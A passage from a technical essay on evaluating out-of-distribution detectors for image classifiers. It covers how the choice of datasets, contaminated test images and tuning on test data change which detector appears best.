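| ODIN v. POD | 4–12 | 13–3 | 8–8 | 16–0 |
| POD v. MSP | 13–3 | 13–3 | 13–3 | 13–3 |

With all the training data, Mahalanobis has the best record, but it loses to ODIN on four dataset pairs and even to plain MSP on two.

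POD isn't the best method, even on the small training sets for which Tajwar and colleagues propose it. It beats Mahalanobis there on 10 dataset pairs, but ODIN beats it on 13. Their abstract mentions only the improvement over Mahalanobis. POD also benefited slightly from OOD data, because they justify its way of combining distances partly by how consistently it performed across the dataset pairs. With 10% of CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, the three versions they tried range from 44.1% to 76.2% AUROC.

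### What changes with 10% of the training data

Mahalanobis beats ODIN on 12 pairs when the networks and detectors get the full training sets, but on only 3 when they get a tenth of each. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the drop to the covariance matrix. A ResNet-34 has 512 features, so the matrix has about 131,000 distinct entries, which have to be estimated from only 5,000 images with a tenth of CIFAR-10. POD's wins against Mahalanobis also rise from 4 to 10, which fits this explanation. But the networks also get much worse (accuracy on CIFAR-100 falls from 79% to 37%), so the covariance matrix may not be the only cause.

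The ranking still reverses when the methods are tuned on OOD data. Mahalanobis then leads ODIN 11–5 on the full data (12–4 by a count from the paper's detailed results) but trails 6–10 on the reduced data. On the reduced data, ODIN wins all ten pairs with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, and Mahalanobis wins all six with SVHN. Without the pairs that use CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, Mahalanobis would have won 6–5.

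The tuned results need some caution, because Tajwar and colleagues chose the best setting for each dataset pair using the same pair they then scored. They chose from 44 combinations for ODIN and 11 for Mahalanobis. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reports that gains from fitting detectors to OOD data do not carry over to an OOD dataset left out of the fitting.

ODIN's 16–0 record against MSP is also less impressive than it looks, because one of the 44 combinations, a temperature of 1 with no nudge, is MSP itself. The best of the 44 should therefore never do worse than MSP on the same network. Yet on the full data, tuned ODIN scores below MSP on two pairs, by 0.9 and 1.8 points. The paper doesn't explain this, and its results tables give no standard deviations, so differences of about a point are weak evidence that one method is better.

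### Two toy datasets

Tajwar and colleagues built two small datasets of points in a plane to show that the disagreement isn't just a matter of implementation. Each dataset has two ID classes and one group of OOD points. One detector is MSP on a linear classifier. The other scores a point by its distance to the nearest training point and treats closer points as more ID-like. Both classify the ID test points perfectly.

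With two classes and a linear boundary, the top probability depends only on a point's distance $d$ from the boundary:

$$\max_k p_k = \frac{1}{1+e^{-cd}},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. Points far from the boundary get high confidence, whether or not there was any training data near them.

In toy dataset 1, the ID classes are tight clusters around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the OOD cluster is around (6.5, 6.5). A boundary midway between the classes passes through (−6, −6), about 5.7 units from the centre of each class. The OOD cluster lies beyond the second class, about 17.7 units from the boundary. MSP therefore gives every OOD point higher confidence than every ID point, so its AUROC is 0%. The distance detector's AUROC is 100%, because ID test points are close to training points, while the OOD points are about 12 units from the centre of the nearest class.

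Neural networks can fail in the same way. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that networks made of piecewise linear units, a very common type, are almost always highly confident far from their training data. But pixel values are bounded, so an image can't be arbitrarily far away.

Toy dataset 2 has a more awkward shape:

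- The first ID class is a ring of nine points around (−5, −5), with a radius of 2.5, plus six outliers near (−0.8, −0.8).
- The second ID class is a ring of 15 points around (8, 8), with the same radius.
- The ten OOD points are near (0, 0), between the outliers and the second class.

The classifier has to put its boundary between the outliers and the second ring. The OOD points are in this gap too, closer to the boundary than any ID point, so they get the lowest confidence and MSP's AUROC is 100%.

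The distance detector now fails because of the outliers. Half of the ID points are used for training, including some of the outliers. The centre of the OOD group is only about 1.1 units from the centre of the outliers, while neighbouring points on the rings are 1.7 units apart in the first class and 1.0 in the second. A test point's nearest neighbours on its ring may also be in the test set, which leaves it further from the training data. The detector therefore rates many ID points as more unusual than the OOD points, and its AUROC is 32.5%.

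This second failure depends on how the detector uses distance. In the paper's appendix, POD's rule (the smallest average distance to a class) gets 100% on toy dataset 2, because averaging over a class dilutes its few outliers. Averaging over both classes together gets 0%, because the OOD points lie between them. POD's rule would also get 100% on toy dataset 1, where the OOD points are far from everything. So neither of the original detectors is always better, but a single detector could handle both toy datasets.

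But we can easily find a case where POD's rule fails. An OOD point at (8, 8), the empty centre of the second ring, has an average squared distance to the ring of $2.5^2 = 6.25$. A point on the ring has an average of about $2 \times 2.5^2 = 12.5$, so POD's rule gives the OOD point a better score than the real members of the class. The nearest-point detector would usually classify this OOD point correctly.

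### Choosing four columns out of 16

Now suppose that a paper has room for four of Tajwar and colleagues' pairs. There are

$$\binom{16}{4} = 1{,}820$$

possible tables. Mahalanobis beats ODIN on 12 pairs (with all the training data and no tuning), so the number of tables in which it wins every column is

$$\binom{12}{4} = 495,$$

or 27% of the total. ODIN wins the other four pairs, so there is exactly $\binom{4}{4} = 1$ table in which ODIN wins every column. Its pairs are CIFAR-10 with SVHN, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 with STL-10, and SVHN with CelebA (where the AUROCs tie at 97.0% and ODIN wins on FNR@95). None of these would look strange in a paper. ODIN also beats MSP and POD in every column of this table, and Mahalanobis, the best method over all 16 pairs, has the lowest average of the four.

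A method doesn't need to win every column to get the bold number under "average". ODIN has a higher average AUROC than Mahalanobis in 268 of the 1,820 tables, or about 15%. Even MSP can come first, although it isn't the best of the four methods on any of the 16 pairs:

| AUROC (ID / OOD) | CIFAR-10 / CelebA | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 / STL-10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
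| MSP | 74.3 | 95.0 | 78.1 | 79.4 | 81.7 |
| ODIN | 67.6 | 95.7 | 78.5 | 79.8 | 80.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 95.1 | 75.3 | 77.6 | 81.0 |
| POD | 77.0 | 94.7 | 76.0 | 78.1 | 81.5 |

MSP ranks first here because ODIN does badly on CelebA and the two distance methods do less well on CIFAR-100. POD ranks first on other sets of four pairs, so any of the four methods can come first with a suitable choice of datasets.

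These counts show how selecting dataset pairs could affect the result, but they don't measure how often authors do it. Few people would run all 16 pairs and then search for the most flattering four. But an author who drops one inconvenient dataset, or stops adding datasets once the results look good, biases the results in the same direction.

The choice of datasets can also change the winner in other fields. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets. By choosing which four datasets to report, a researcher could present 46% of the methods as the best and 77% as among the top three. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 55 language models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. The 70 ways of choosing four of those tasks produced six different winners.

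*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) gives a more extreme example. It modifies a standard distance measure to ignore the first quarter of every time series, which is obviously a bad idea. The modified measure still beat the baseline on each of 20 datasets that the paper deliberately cherry-picked.

### Is the problem too broad to have a winner?

Tajwar and colleagues conclude that the usual definition of OOD detection is too broad, since it covers both images of house numbers and images of animals that closely resemble the in-distribution classes.

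Theory supports them up to a point. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that the ideal detector for a known OOD distribution ranks inputs by the ratio

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{ID})}{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}.$$

The ideal detector ranks inputs by the ratio of their density under the in-distribution to their density under the out-of-distribution (OOD) distribution, so changing the OOD distribution changes the ideal ranking. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no method can guarantee better-than-chance performance without assumptions about which OOD distributions matter.

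Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that a detector can learn to separate ID from OOD data, given enough ID data, if there is a gap of at least some fixed size between the two. Having no overlap isn't enough, because any finite sample is compatible with infinitely many versions of the problem. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties like this gap.

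The theorems rule out a detector that is guaranteed to work on every OOD input, but one detector could still be better than its rivals on most of the images people care about, which is what a method paper usually claims.

On the full data, Mahalanobis is arguably such a method. It has the highest average AUROC of the four and beats each of the others on at least 12 of the 16 pairs. Tajwar and colleagues apply a very demanding standard when they say that no method is consistently better because none of their untuned counts is 0 or 16. Someone with a large training set and no idea what OOD inputs to expect could reasonably choose Mahalanobis on this evidence, even though it sometimes loses.

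The trouble is deciding what to average over. These are the average AUROCs without tuning, calculated from the paper's results:

| | All data, 16 pairs | 10% of data, 16 pairs | 10% of data, without SVHN as OOD (14 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.4 | 77.2 | 79.9 |
| ODIN | 88.5 | 77.8 | 81.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 89.9 | 77.6 | 76.4 |
| POD | 89.6 | 78.4 | 79.7 |

Mahalanobis leads ODIN by 1.4 points on the full data, but most of that lead comes from three pairs: CIFAR-10 with CelebA, CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, and CIFAR-100 with SVHN. Over the other 13 pairs, the lead is only 0.2 points.

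With 10% of the data, the ranking depends on whether SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, is included as an OOD dataset. With SVHN, POD comes first and Mahalanobis is close behind ODIN, but without it, ODIN comes first and Mahalanobis is last by a clear margin. ODIN does very badly at detecting SVHN images (55.5% and 52.8% AUROC), while Mahalanobis gets 89.7% and 82.3%.

The winner also depends on the type of average. Dehghani and colleagues discuss several alternatives to the mean score, including the average rank, which ignores how large each win is. With 10% of the data and all 16 pairs, POD has the best mean score, but ODIN has a much better average rank, about 1.6 against 2.4. Neither average is correct in general. The average rank hides ODIN's failures on house numbers, which should matter to a user who can't tolerate a disastrous result on one kind of input.

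Testing on more datasets doesn't necessarily produce a clear winner. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) compared seven detectors on 17 ID datasets, using CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to class names. Mahalanobis has the lowest mean FPR@95, 34.9%, over the 16 datasets included in the average. But it accepts 96% of the OOD images when ImageNet-1K is the ID dataset. NegLabel, which also compares each image with thousands of words that aren't ID classes, has a slightly worse mean (36.5%) and a slightly better worst case (89%). Every detector has an FPR@95 above 80% on at least one ID dataset.

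On 11 of those 16 datasets, some OOD images may show ID classes, so part of the measured failure may not be real. De la Jara and colleagues also report a stricter average over the other five datasets, with equal weight for the ImageNet, CIFAR and handwritten-digit groups. Both averages are defensible, but they have different winners. On the stricter average, the best of the same detectors is GL-MCM, a softmax score that is also computed on parts of the image, with 38.1% against 40.0% for Mahalanobis (lower is better). On the 16-dataset average, GL-MCM is far behind at 52.4%.

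A fair comparison also needs to average over models. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested detectors on 56 models and found that the interaction between model and detector alone explained over 20% of the variation in performance.

OOD datasets have no natural population from which to draw a fair sample. Researchers mostly use what others have collected, which is why images of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) appear so often. The claim that a method is "best on average" is meaningful once a paper specifies which datasets it averages over, but it is useful only to people whose inputs resemble those datasets.

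Tajwar and colleagues recommend looking for narrower problems in which detectors perform consistently, but narrowing the problem doesn't always help. Their small-data setting is narrower than the general problem, yet ODIN still won on some dataset pairs and Mahalanobis on others. They also cite a 2020 comparison by Ruff and colleagues of nine anomaly detectors, limited to corrupted or defective images of known classes, in which the order of the detectors still differed between two datasets.

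Restricting the OOD images themselves is more promising. In their 2020 benchmarks, for example, Ahmed and Courville leave one class out of training and treat its images as OOD. A hospital could leave out each disease in its records in turn and choose the detector that best catches the omitted ones. That detector might be bad at spotting house numbers, which the hospital doesn't need it to do.

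## Faulty test images and what they reward

A careful choice of datasets doesn't help much if the images in them are faulty. An "OOD" image may show an ID object. It may be easy to spot because of a trivial difference from the ID images, such as the method used to shrink it. Or researchers may have picked it because one network gets it wrong. These faults can help some detectors more than others, which makes a comparison unfair.

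### Known objects in "unknown" images

The thousand classes of ImageNet-1K cover so many everyday things that photographs without any of them are hard to find. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) drew 400 random images from each of the usual OOD test sets for ImageNet-1K, checked them by eye for ID objects, and released the images that had none as small cleaned samples. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (*Fi-ImageNet-1k*, 2026) ran 21 post-hoc detectors on both the full sets and the cleaned samples, using EVA02-L, a large pretrained transformer. The last two columns below give the lowest FPR@95 that any of the 21 reached.

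| Test set | Images with an ID object | Best FPR@95, full set | Best FPR@95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| COOD | 38.2% | 13.8% | 9.0% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | 48.2% | 35.7% |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9% | 11.9% | 7.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
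| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

Some of this contamination is visible in the class names. For example, Places has a class called "hayfield", and ImageNet-1K has one called "hay". But removing such classes isn't enough, because ID objects also turn up by accident. A photograph of a table knife may include a plate, and many of the "striped" images in Textures are of zebras. Plates and zebras are both ImageNet-1K classes.

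Let $c$ be the share of test images with an ID object, $a$ the share of those images that a detector accepts, and $f$ the share of truly OOD images that it accepts. The measured false positive rate is then

$$\text{FPR} = c\,a + (1-c)\,f.$$

A detector can get a better score by lowering either $a$ or $f$, although lowering $a$ means making more mistakes. If $c$ is 60%, a detector with $a = 90\%$ and $f = 20\%$ has a measured rate of 62%. Another with $a = 50\%$ and $f = 40\%$ has a measured rate of 46% and ranks higher, even though it misses twice as many truly OOD images.

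Bitterwolf and colleagues give a real example, a photograph of a flying fox with some oranges in the background. ImageNet-1K has a class for oranges but none for flying foxes. A strong vision transformer recognizes the oranges with enough confidence to accept the image as in-distribution, which counts as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 misclassifies the animal as a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so it flags the image as out-of-distribution, which counts as correct.

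The best scores on several of the full sets are too good. On Places, a faultless detector would accept about 95% of the images with ID objects and none of the others, giving an FPR@95 of about 57%. The best of the 21 detectors scored 25.3%. Even if it caught every truly OOD image, it must have rejected more than half of the images with ID objects. Some of those objects are small or partly hidden, so it's understandable that a network misses them, but missing them shouldn't improve its score.

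Cleaning the test sets can also change how far apart two detectors are. These are Bitterwolf and colleagues' FPR@95 figures for a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the much larger collection from which ImageNet-1K comes:

| | Places, uncleaned | Places, cleaned | Species, uncleaned | Species, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 59.5 | 39.9 | 66.2 | 40.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 58.3 | 32.0 | 49.5 | 16.3 |

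On Places, Mahalanobis leads MSP by 1.2 points before cleaning and by 7.9 points after. Someone who saw only the first result might reasonably conclude that Mahalanobis wasn't worth the added complexity.

In Rozumnyi and colleagues' results, the best rate on each set, averaged over the 11 sets, falls from 22.6% to 12.2% after cleaning, so nearly half of the apparent error disappears. The best detector also changes on seven of the 11 sets, but this result is weaker because the cleaned samples contain only 151 to 383 images. The winning rate on SSB-easy, 7.3%, corresponds to 11 images out of 151, and a difference of two or three images could easily change the winner. The comparison also covers only one network.

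Bitterwolf and colleagues built a larger clean set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They looked at every image themselves and dropped any that were unclear. On one pretrained transformer, the best detector changes from ViM on the older, contaminated sets to Mahalanobis on NINCO, and a variant called relative Mahalanobis rises from sixth place to second. (The variant subtracts the input's distance from the training data as a whole, so that an image doesn't get a bad score just for being generally odd.)

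Part of this change in ranking is the familiar effect of switching datasets rather than a result of removing ID objects. On the cleaned samples of the older sets, ViM and Mahalanobis tie with an average FPR@95 of 22.4%. Mahalanobis is ahead only on NINCO, with 27.5% against ViM's 32.6%. NINCO has different images, and more than half of its classes are species from the Species set.

OpenOOD is cleaner than many older tests, but it still contains faulty images. For its CIFAR-10 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues left out 1,203 TinyImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images that overlap with the ID classes. But their near-OOD group for ImageNet-1K consists of NINCO and SSB-hard, and about 42% of SSB-hard images contain an ID object. ASH's two-point lead over MSP in that group was measured partly on those images.

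### Changes in appearance

An OOD set can contain no ID objects and still be too easy to tell apart from the ID images. To test a CIFAR-10 network on LSUN or TinyImageNet, researchers first have to shrink the images. Careless shrinking leaves jagged edges and speckle that CIFAR images don't have, so a detector can score well by reacting to these artefacts, regardless of what the image shows. *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) reported such artefacts in the resized LSUN and TinyImageNet sets that ODIN had made popular, and provided corrected versions.

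ImageNet test sets can have a subtler form of the same problem. OOD photographs collected from a different website, with different search terms and annotators, may include more close-ups, text or plain backgrounds. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to remove this covariate shift and keep only the semantic shift. They took their OOD images from ImageNet-21K, which was collected in the same way as ImageNet-1K.

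Finding really new classes was the hard part. Yang and colleagues dropped every class above or below an ImageNet-1K class in the WordNet hierarchy ("frozen dessert", for example, includes ice cream). They also dropped all living things, because the hierarchy is unreliable for them, and classes that people can't tell apart by eye, such as viola and violin. This left 31,807 images in 637 classes. The final check for mislabelled images took six hours, less than a second per image for a single reviewer, so a few ID objects probably remain.

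They then ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks, and the table gives the average AUROCs. The ID images are ordinary ImageNet-1K photographs in the first two columns and come from ImageNet-R in the third. ImageNet-R has drawings, toys, origami and other renditions of 200 ImageNet-1K classes.

| | ImageNet-1K v. OpenImage-O | ImageNet-1K v. ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R v. ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
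| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 |
| Maximum cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 36.3 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 |
| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 | 35.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 37.8 |
| KNN | 76.0 | 59.3 | 36.9 |

On OpenImage-O, a hand-checked set from a different source, ASH beats MSP by 5.5 points and ViM beats it by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH is slightly worse than MSP and ViM equals it. The largest gain over MSP there is 0.9 points, from maximum cosine, a version of maximum logit that leaves out the length of the feature vector. OpenImage-O has little contamination, so ID objects can't explain much of the difference between the results on the two sets.

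Yang and colleagues looked at the images on which each detector disagreed most with MSP. ViM tended to flag pictures that look like textures, and ASH pictures with text. OpenImage-O seems to have more such images, which would explain why both detectors do so well on it.

The small gain that maximum logit keeps over MSP comes from ID images that the network misclassifies. It ranks these above OOD images more often than MSP does (61.8% against 54.7%), but is no better than MSP at separating new classes from the ID images that the network classifies correctly (an AUROC of 86.3% against 86.9%). It is debatable whether a detector should accept images that the network misclassifies.

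None of the 13 networks that Yang and colleagues tested is a transformer, and on NINCO several feature-based detectors beat MSP by around 20 points when the network is a pretrained one. They also took each detector's settings from its original paper without tuning them to the 13 networks, which may partly explain why ReAct does so badly. So the study is good evidence that the gains of ASH and ViM on OpenImage-O depend on the kind of image, but weaker evidence that newer detectors offer no improvement.

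Two further experiments strengthen the evidence that the detectors react to appearance. Drawings might be easier to detect only because they are further from ImageNet photographs than new classes are, so Yang and colleagues used a separate network to measure each image's distance from its nearest ImageNet-1K photograph. At equal distances, energy, ViM and ReAct still detected ImageNet-R's renditions more easily than the new classes in ImageNet-OOD, while MSP showed no clear difference.

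They also ran detectors on networks with random weights. Such a network hasn't learned any classes, so nothing is ID or OOD for it, and every AUROC should be about 50%. AUROC was about 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors consistently rated blurred photographs as OOD and noisy ones as ID, which can only be due to how the images look.

### When ID images change their appearance

A deployed classifier will receive blurred, badly lit and oddly framed pictures of the classes it was trained on. Standard tests hardly cover this, because their in-distribution (ID) images come from the same source as the training data. OpenOOD's full-spectrum test adds images of the training classes with a changed appearance and counts them as ID, so a detector has to accept them while still flagging new classes. In Zhang and colleagues' results, most detectors score more than ten points lower on this test than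 on the standard one.

The last column of the table above is a harsher form of this test because all its ID images are renditions. Every detector scores below 50%, which means it usually rates a cartoon or toy version of a known class as more unusual than a photograph of an unknown class. The detectors also rank differently, with MSP sixth of the nine on OpenImage-O but first here. MSP is also first when the ID images are sketches or corrupted photographs.

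Rejecting a strange drawing is sensible if the classifier would have got it wrong, but has no benefit if the classifier would have got it right. Yang and colleagues therefore also measured how often detectors rejected images that the network classified correctly. They set each detector's threshold so that it rejected 75% of ImageNet-OOD. MSP then rejected 18% of the correctly classified images among ordinary ImageNet photographs, and ViM rejected 22%. Among the correctly classified images in ImageNet-R, MSP rejected 42%, energy 61% and ViM 69%.

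One photograph of an ostrich illustrates the effect. MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all scored the original higher than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. After Yang and colleagues zoomed in on the bird, the network still recognized it with 98% confidence and MSP still scored it higher than 95% of the OOD images, but ViM and ReAct scored it higher than only about 61%.

### Images picked because a network fails on them

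ImageNet-O has 2,000 images from ImageNet-21K classes outside ImageNet-1K. To make the test difficult, its makers kept images that a ResNet-50 assigned to some ID class with high probability. MSP uses that probability as its score, so they were choosing images on which MSP fails. If the selection is strict enough, MSP's AUROC falls below 50%, which is worse than scoring at random. Any detector that often disagrees with MSP gets an advantage, whether or not it is better at recognizing OOD images in general.

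The way ImageNet-O's images were selected also makes them difficult mainly for networks like the one used to select them. In Rozumnyi and colleagues' tests on 14 older OOD sets (including the cleaned ones), ImageNet-O is the second-hardest for a ResNet-50, where the best of the 21 detectors has an FPR@95 of 69.2%. For EVA02-L, it is only the eighth-hardest, at 18.0%.

A classifier may also be confident that it sees an ID object because the object is really there, and about a fifth of ImageNet-O images contain one. Papers still use the set. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes it as a valuable benchmark alongside NINCO and ImageNet-OOD.

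### The 655 images in Fi-ImageNet-1k

Rozumnyi and colleagues found a way to get hard images without using a detector to choose them. ImageNet-1K's validation set, which nearly everyone uses as the ID test data, has labelling errors. A recent project re-labelled all 50,000 images and couldn't confidently assign 2,597 to any class. Two annotators independently examined each of these images, using a description by GPT-5.4, a reverse image search and pictures of similar ID classes. A third joined when they disagreed.

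They found that 962 of the images did show an ID object and that 980 were too unclear to decide. The remaining 655, which make up Fi-ImageNet-1k, show something specific that isn't in ImageNet-1K. One shows a black-footed cat labeled "lynx", and another shows a cloudy sky labeled "wool". The OOD images come from the same source as the ID images, so a detector should have little difference in style to exploit.

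The discovery also means that the usual ID test data is slightly contaminated. The 655 images make up 1.3% of the validation set, and a detector at the standard threshold rejects only 5% of the set. The effect is small in practice because even the best combinations flag only about a third of these images, which accounts for less than half a percentage point of that 5%.

The table shows the lowest FPR@95 on the new set for each of eight networks. The Mahalanobis family consists of the original method, relative Mahalanobis, and a "++" version of each that first scales the features to length 1.

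| Network | Best of the Mahalanobis family | Best of the other 17 detectors | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 85.8 |
| SwinV2-B | 75.6 | 73.3 | 78.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 69.2 | 70.8 | 78.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 69.0 | 70.8 | 78.3 |
| DINOv2-g | 69.3 | 68.7 | 79.1 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 67.8 | 69.2 | 77.3 |
| EVA02-L | 65.0 | 66.7 | 70.5 |
| DINOv3-7B | 64.4 | 67.2 | 80.2 |

Every combination of network and detector accepts at least 64.4% of the OOD images. On EVA02-L, the lowest rate is 65.0%, compared with 16.9% on NINCO. Mahalanobis-family detectors have the lowest rates on six of the eight networks, by 1.4 to 2.9 points.

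A family with four members has four chances to win, like a new method entered in several versions. But relative Mahalanobis++ alone also beats all 17 detectors outside the family on the same six networks, though by only 0.3 points on ViT-B/16. The version matters greatly on DINOv3-7B, where relative Mahalanobis++ is the best of the 21 detectors, while the original Mahalanobis accepts 93.0% of the OOD images and ranks second to last.

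The leads are small for a test set of this size. With 655 images, a rate of 65% has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so a different sample of similar images could easily change the rate by three points. Comparisons between detectors are somewhat more precise than this suggests, because all the detectors are tested on the same images. Rozumnyi and colleagues drew random samples of 655 images from the larger sets and found that the overall order of the detectors stayed nearly the same, but they warn that a sample this small may not separate the top few. The family's lead over MSP, which ranges from 2.4 to 15.8 points, is mostly more reliable than its lead over the runner-up.

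It is also unclear how much a win on these images helps a user. Each image passed ImageNet's original human checks, so the set contains only things that people mistook for an ID class, and more than half are near relatives of the labeled class. The training images went through similar checks, so some networks were probably trained on black-footed cats labeled "lynx" and learned to accept them. The task isn't impossible, since SigLIP 2, a model that matches images to text, accepted only 6.0% of the OOD images when given the names of the 522 classes they belong to. But nobody would have that list in advance.

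A detector that does well on difficult photographs can still fail on very easy inputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues made 17 sets of simple synthetic images, such as plain colours and noise, that any detector ought to flag. On a pretrained ConvNeXt-B, relative Mahalanobis beats MSP on NINCO, with an FPR@95 of 42.4% against 47.2%. But it accepts every all-black, all-grey and all-white image, the kind a broken or covered camera might produce, whereas MSP accepts none of them.

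## Tuning and training on the data used for the test

A comparison is unfair if researchers used the test images, or images very like them, to build the detector, even if the test images are clean. Most detectors have settings to choose, and some train on OOD images. If researchers use the test data to choose the settings or the training images, the detector benefits from information that a user may not have.

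### Seven test sets, six versions of ODIN

ODIN has two settings, the temperature $T$ and the size $\varepsilon$ of the change it makes to each pixel. Liang and colleagues tried 10 values of $T$ and 21 of $\varepsilon$, or 210 combinations. For each OOD dataset, they set aside 1,000 images, chose the combination with the lowest FPR@95 on those images, and tested it on the rest.

ODIN was tuned and tested on different OOD images, so Zhang and colleagues are slightly too harsh when they list it among the methods whose hyperparameters came from test samples. But the tuning images came from the same dataset as the test images, and the chosen settings differ between datasets. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the best nudge was 0.0018 for shrunken scene photographs and 0.0038 for cropped ones. The best temperature was 1,000 for photographs and 1 for random noise. Across the seven OOD datasets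 tested on this network, ODIN used six different combinations of nudge and temperature. The seven scores therefore come from several versions of ODIN, each adjusted for the kind of OOD input it was tested on.

Liang and colleagues argue that the choice of tuning data hardly matters. On each of three test sets, they got similar false positive rates whichever of six OOD datasets they tuned ODIN on. This evidence is useful, but it comes from a favourable case. All three test sets consist of photographs shrunk to CIFAR size, and the networks were trained on CIFAR-10, where the DenseNet's best settings were identical for six of the seven OOD datasets. ODIN's gains over MSP are often tens of points, though, so a small advantage from tuning wouldn't explain them away. On shrunken TinyImageNet images, for example, ODIN reduces the CIFAR-10 DenseNet's FPR@95 from 40.8% to 7.5%.

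The full Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues has more to fit, because it needs a nudge size and a weight for each layer of the network. A weighted sum fitted to separate ID images from known OOD images is really a small classifier for those OOD images. A user who had no house numbers to tune on might get much less of the roughly five-point gain that these additions brought on SVHN. (Tuning barely changed the contest between ODIN and Mahalanobis in Tajwar and colleagues' full-data comparison, but their version used a single layer and so had no weights to fit.)

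### The best of ten equal configurations

Choosing settings on the test images themselves adds a second problem, which is purely statistical. Suppose that a detector has ten configurations that are equally good, and that each measured AUROC has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. A single configuration has a 93.3% chance of scoring less than 1.5 points above its true value. The chance that all ten do is

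$$0.933^{10} \approx 0.50,$$

so half the time the best of the ten looks at least 1.5 points better than it is. The average exaggeration is 1.54 points. It grows slowly with the number of configurations, from 0.56 points for two to 2.25 for 50 and about 2.8 for 210, the size of ODIN's grid.

MSP has no settings to tune, so its score isn't raised in this way. A new method with ten configurations could therefore beat an equally good baseline by 1.5 points on average. For comparison, Park and colleagues report an average gain of 1.63 points for FOLD, although they chose its settings on separate validation images.

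An error of one point is plausible for some detectors. In OpenOOD's near-OOD results for CIFAR-10, the standard deviation over three training runs is 1.04 points for ASH and 0.25 for MSP. But the errors of different configurations are rarely independent, because researchers usually test them all on the same network and the same images. If the errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the exaggeration for ten configurations becomes

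$$1.54\,\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

points, which is only 0.49 when $\rho = 0.9$. Neighbouring settings in ODIN's grid probably have highly correlated errors.

Testing the best-scoring configuration on images that weren't used for tuning removes the part of the exaggeration that comes from which images were chosen. Liang and colleagues did this by leaving their tuning images out of the test. But a configuration that is truly better on one source of OOD images can still be worse on others.

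### Choosing a checkpoint for OpenGAN

A network changes throughout training, so researchers have to choose which saved version, or checkpoint, to use. The last one is fine for most classifiers, but the choice matters a great deal for the detector described in *OpenGAN* (Kong and Ramanan, 2021).

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. A generator produces fake data, and a discriminator learns to tell the fakes from real data. In OpenGAN, the real data are ID images or their features, and the detector's score is the discriminator's estimate of how likely an input is to be real. The basic version, OpenGAN-0, never trains on OOD images.

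If training goes too well, the fakes become indistinguishable from ID data, and the discriminator becomes useless as a detector. Kong and Ramanan found that neither the last checkpoint nor the one with the lowest training error worked, so they kept the checkpoint that best separated ID images from a validation set of real OOD images.

One experiment in the OpenGAN paper trained a network on six randomly chosen CIFAR-10 classes and treated the other four as OOD. OpenGAN-0 reached an AUROC of 97.3%, against 95.0% for the best competitor, a score copied from that competitor's own paper. OpenGAN reports the 97.3% on the validation set and describes no separate test set for this experiment, so the same images appear to have been used to select the checkpoint and to compute the score.

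When Zhang and colleagues ran OpenGAN on OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 benchmark, its AUROC was 53.7% on near-OOD data and 54.6% on far-OOD data, barely better than guessing. MSP scored higher on OpenOOD (88.0% near-OOD, 90.7% far-OOD) than in Kong and Ramanan's experiment (75.7%), so OpenGAN's low scores don't simply reflect a harder task.

It would be easy to attribute the whole drop of about 43 points to test-set selection, but the evidence doesn't support that. OpenOOD also uses real OOD images to choose checkpoints, and for CIFAR-10 these come from TinyImageNet, the source of one of the test sets. Kong and Ramanan also ran tests in which the selection data and the test data came from different datasets. They used TinyImageNet as ID and CIFAR-10, SVHN, handwritten digits (MNIST) and street scenes (Cityscapes) as OOD, in all 16 combinations. These are the average AUROCs, calculated from their results:

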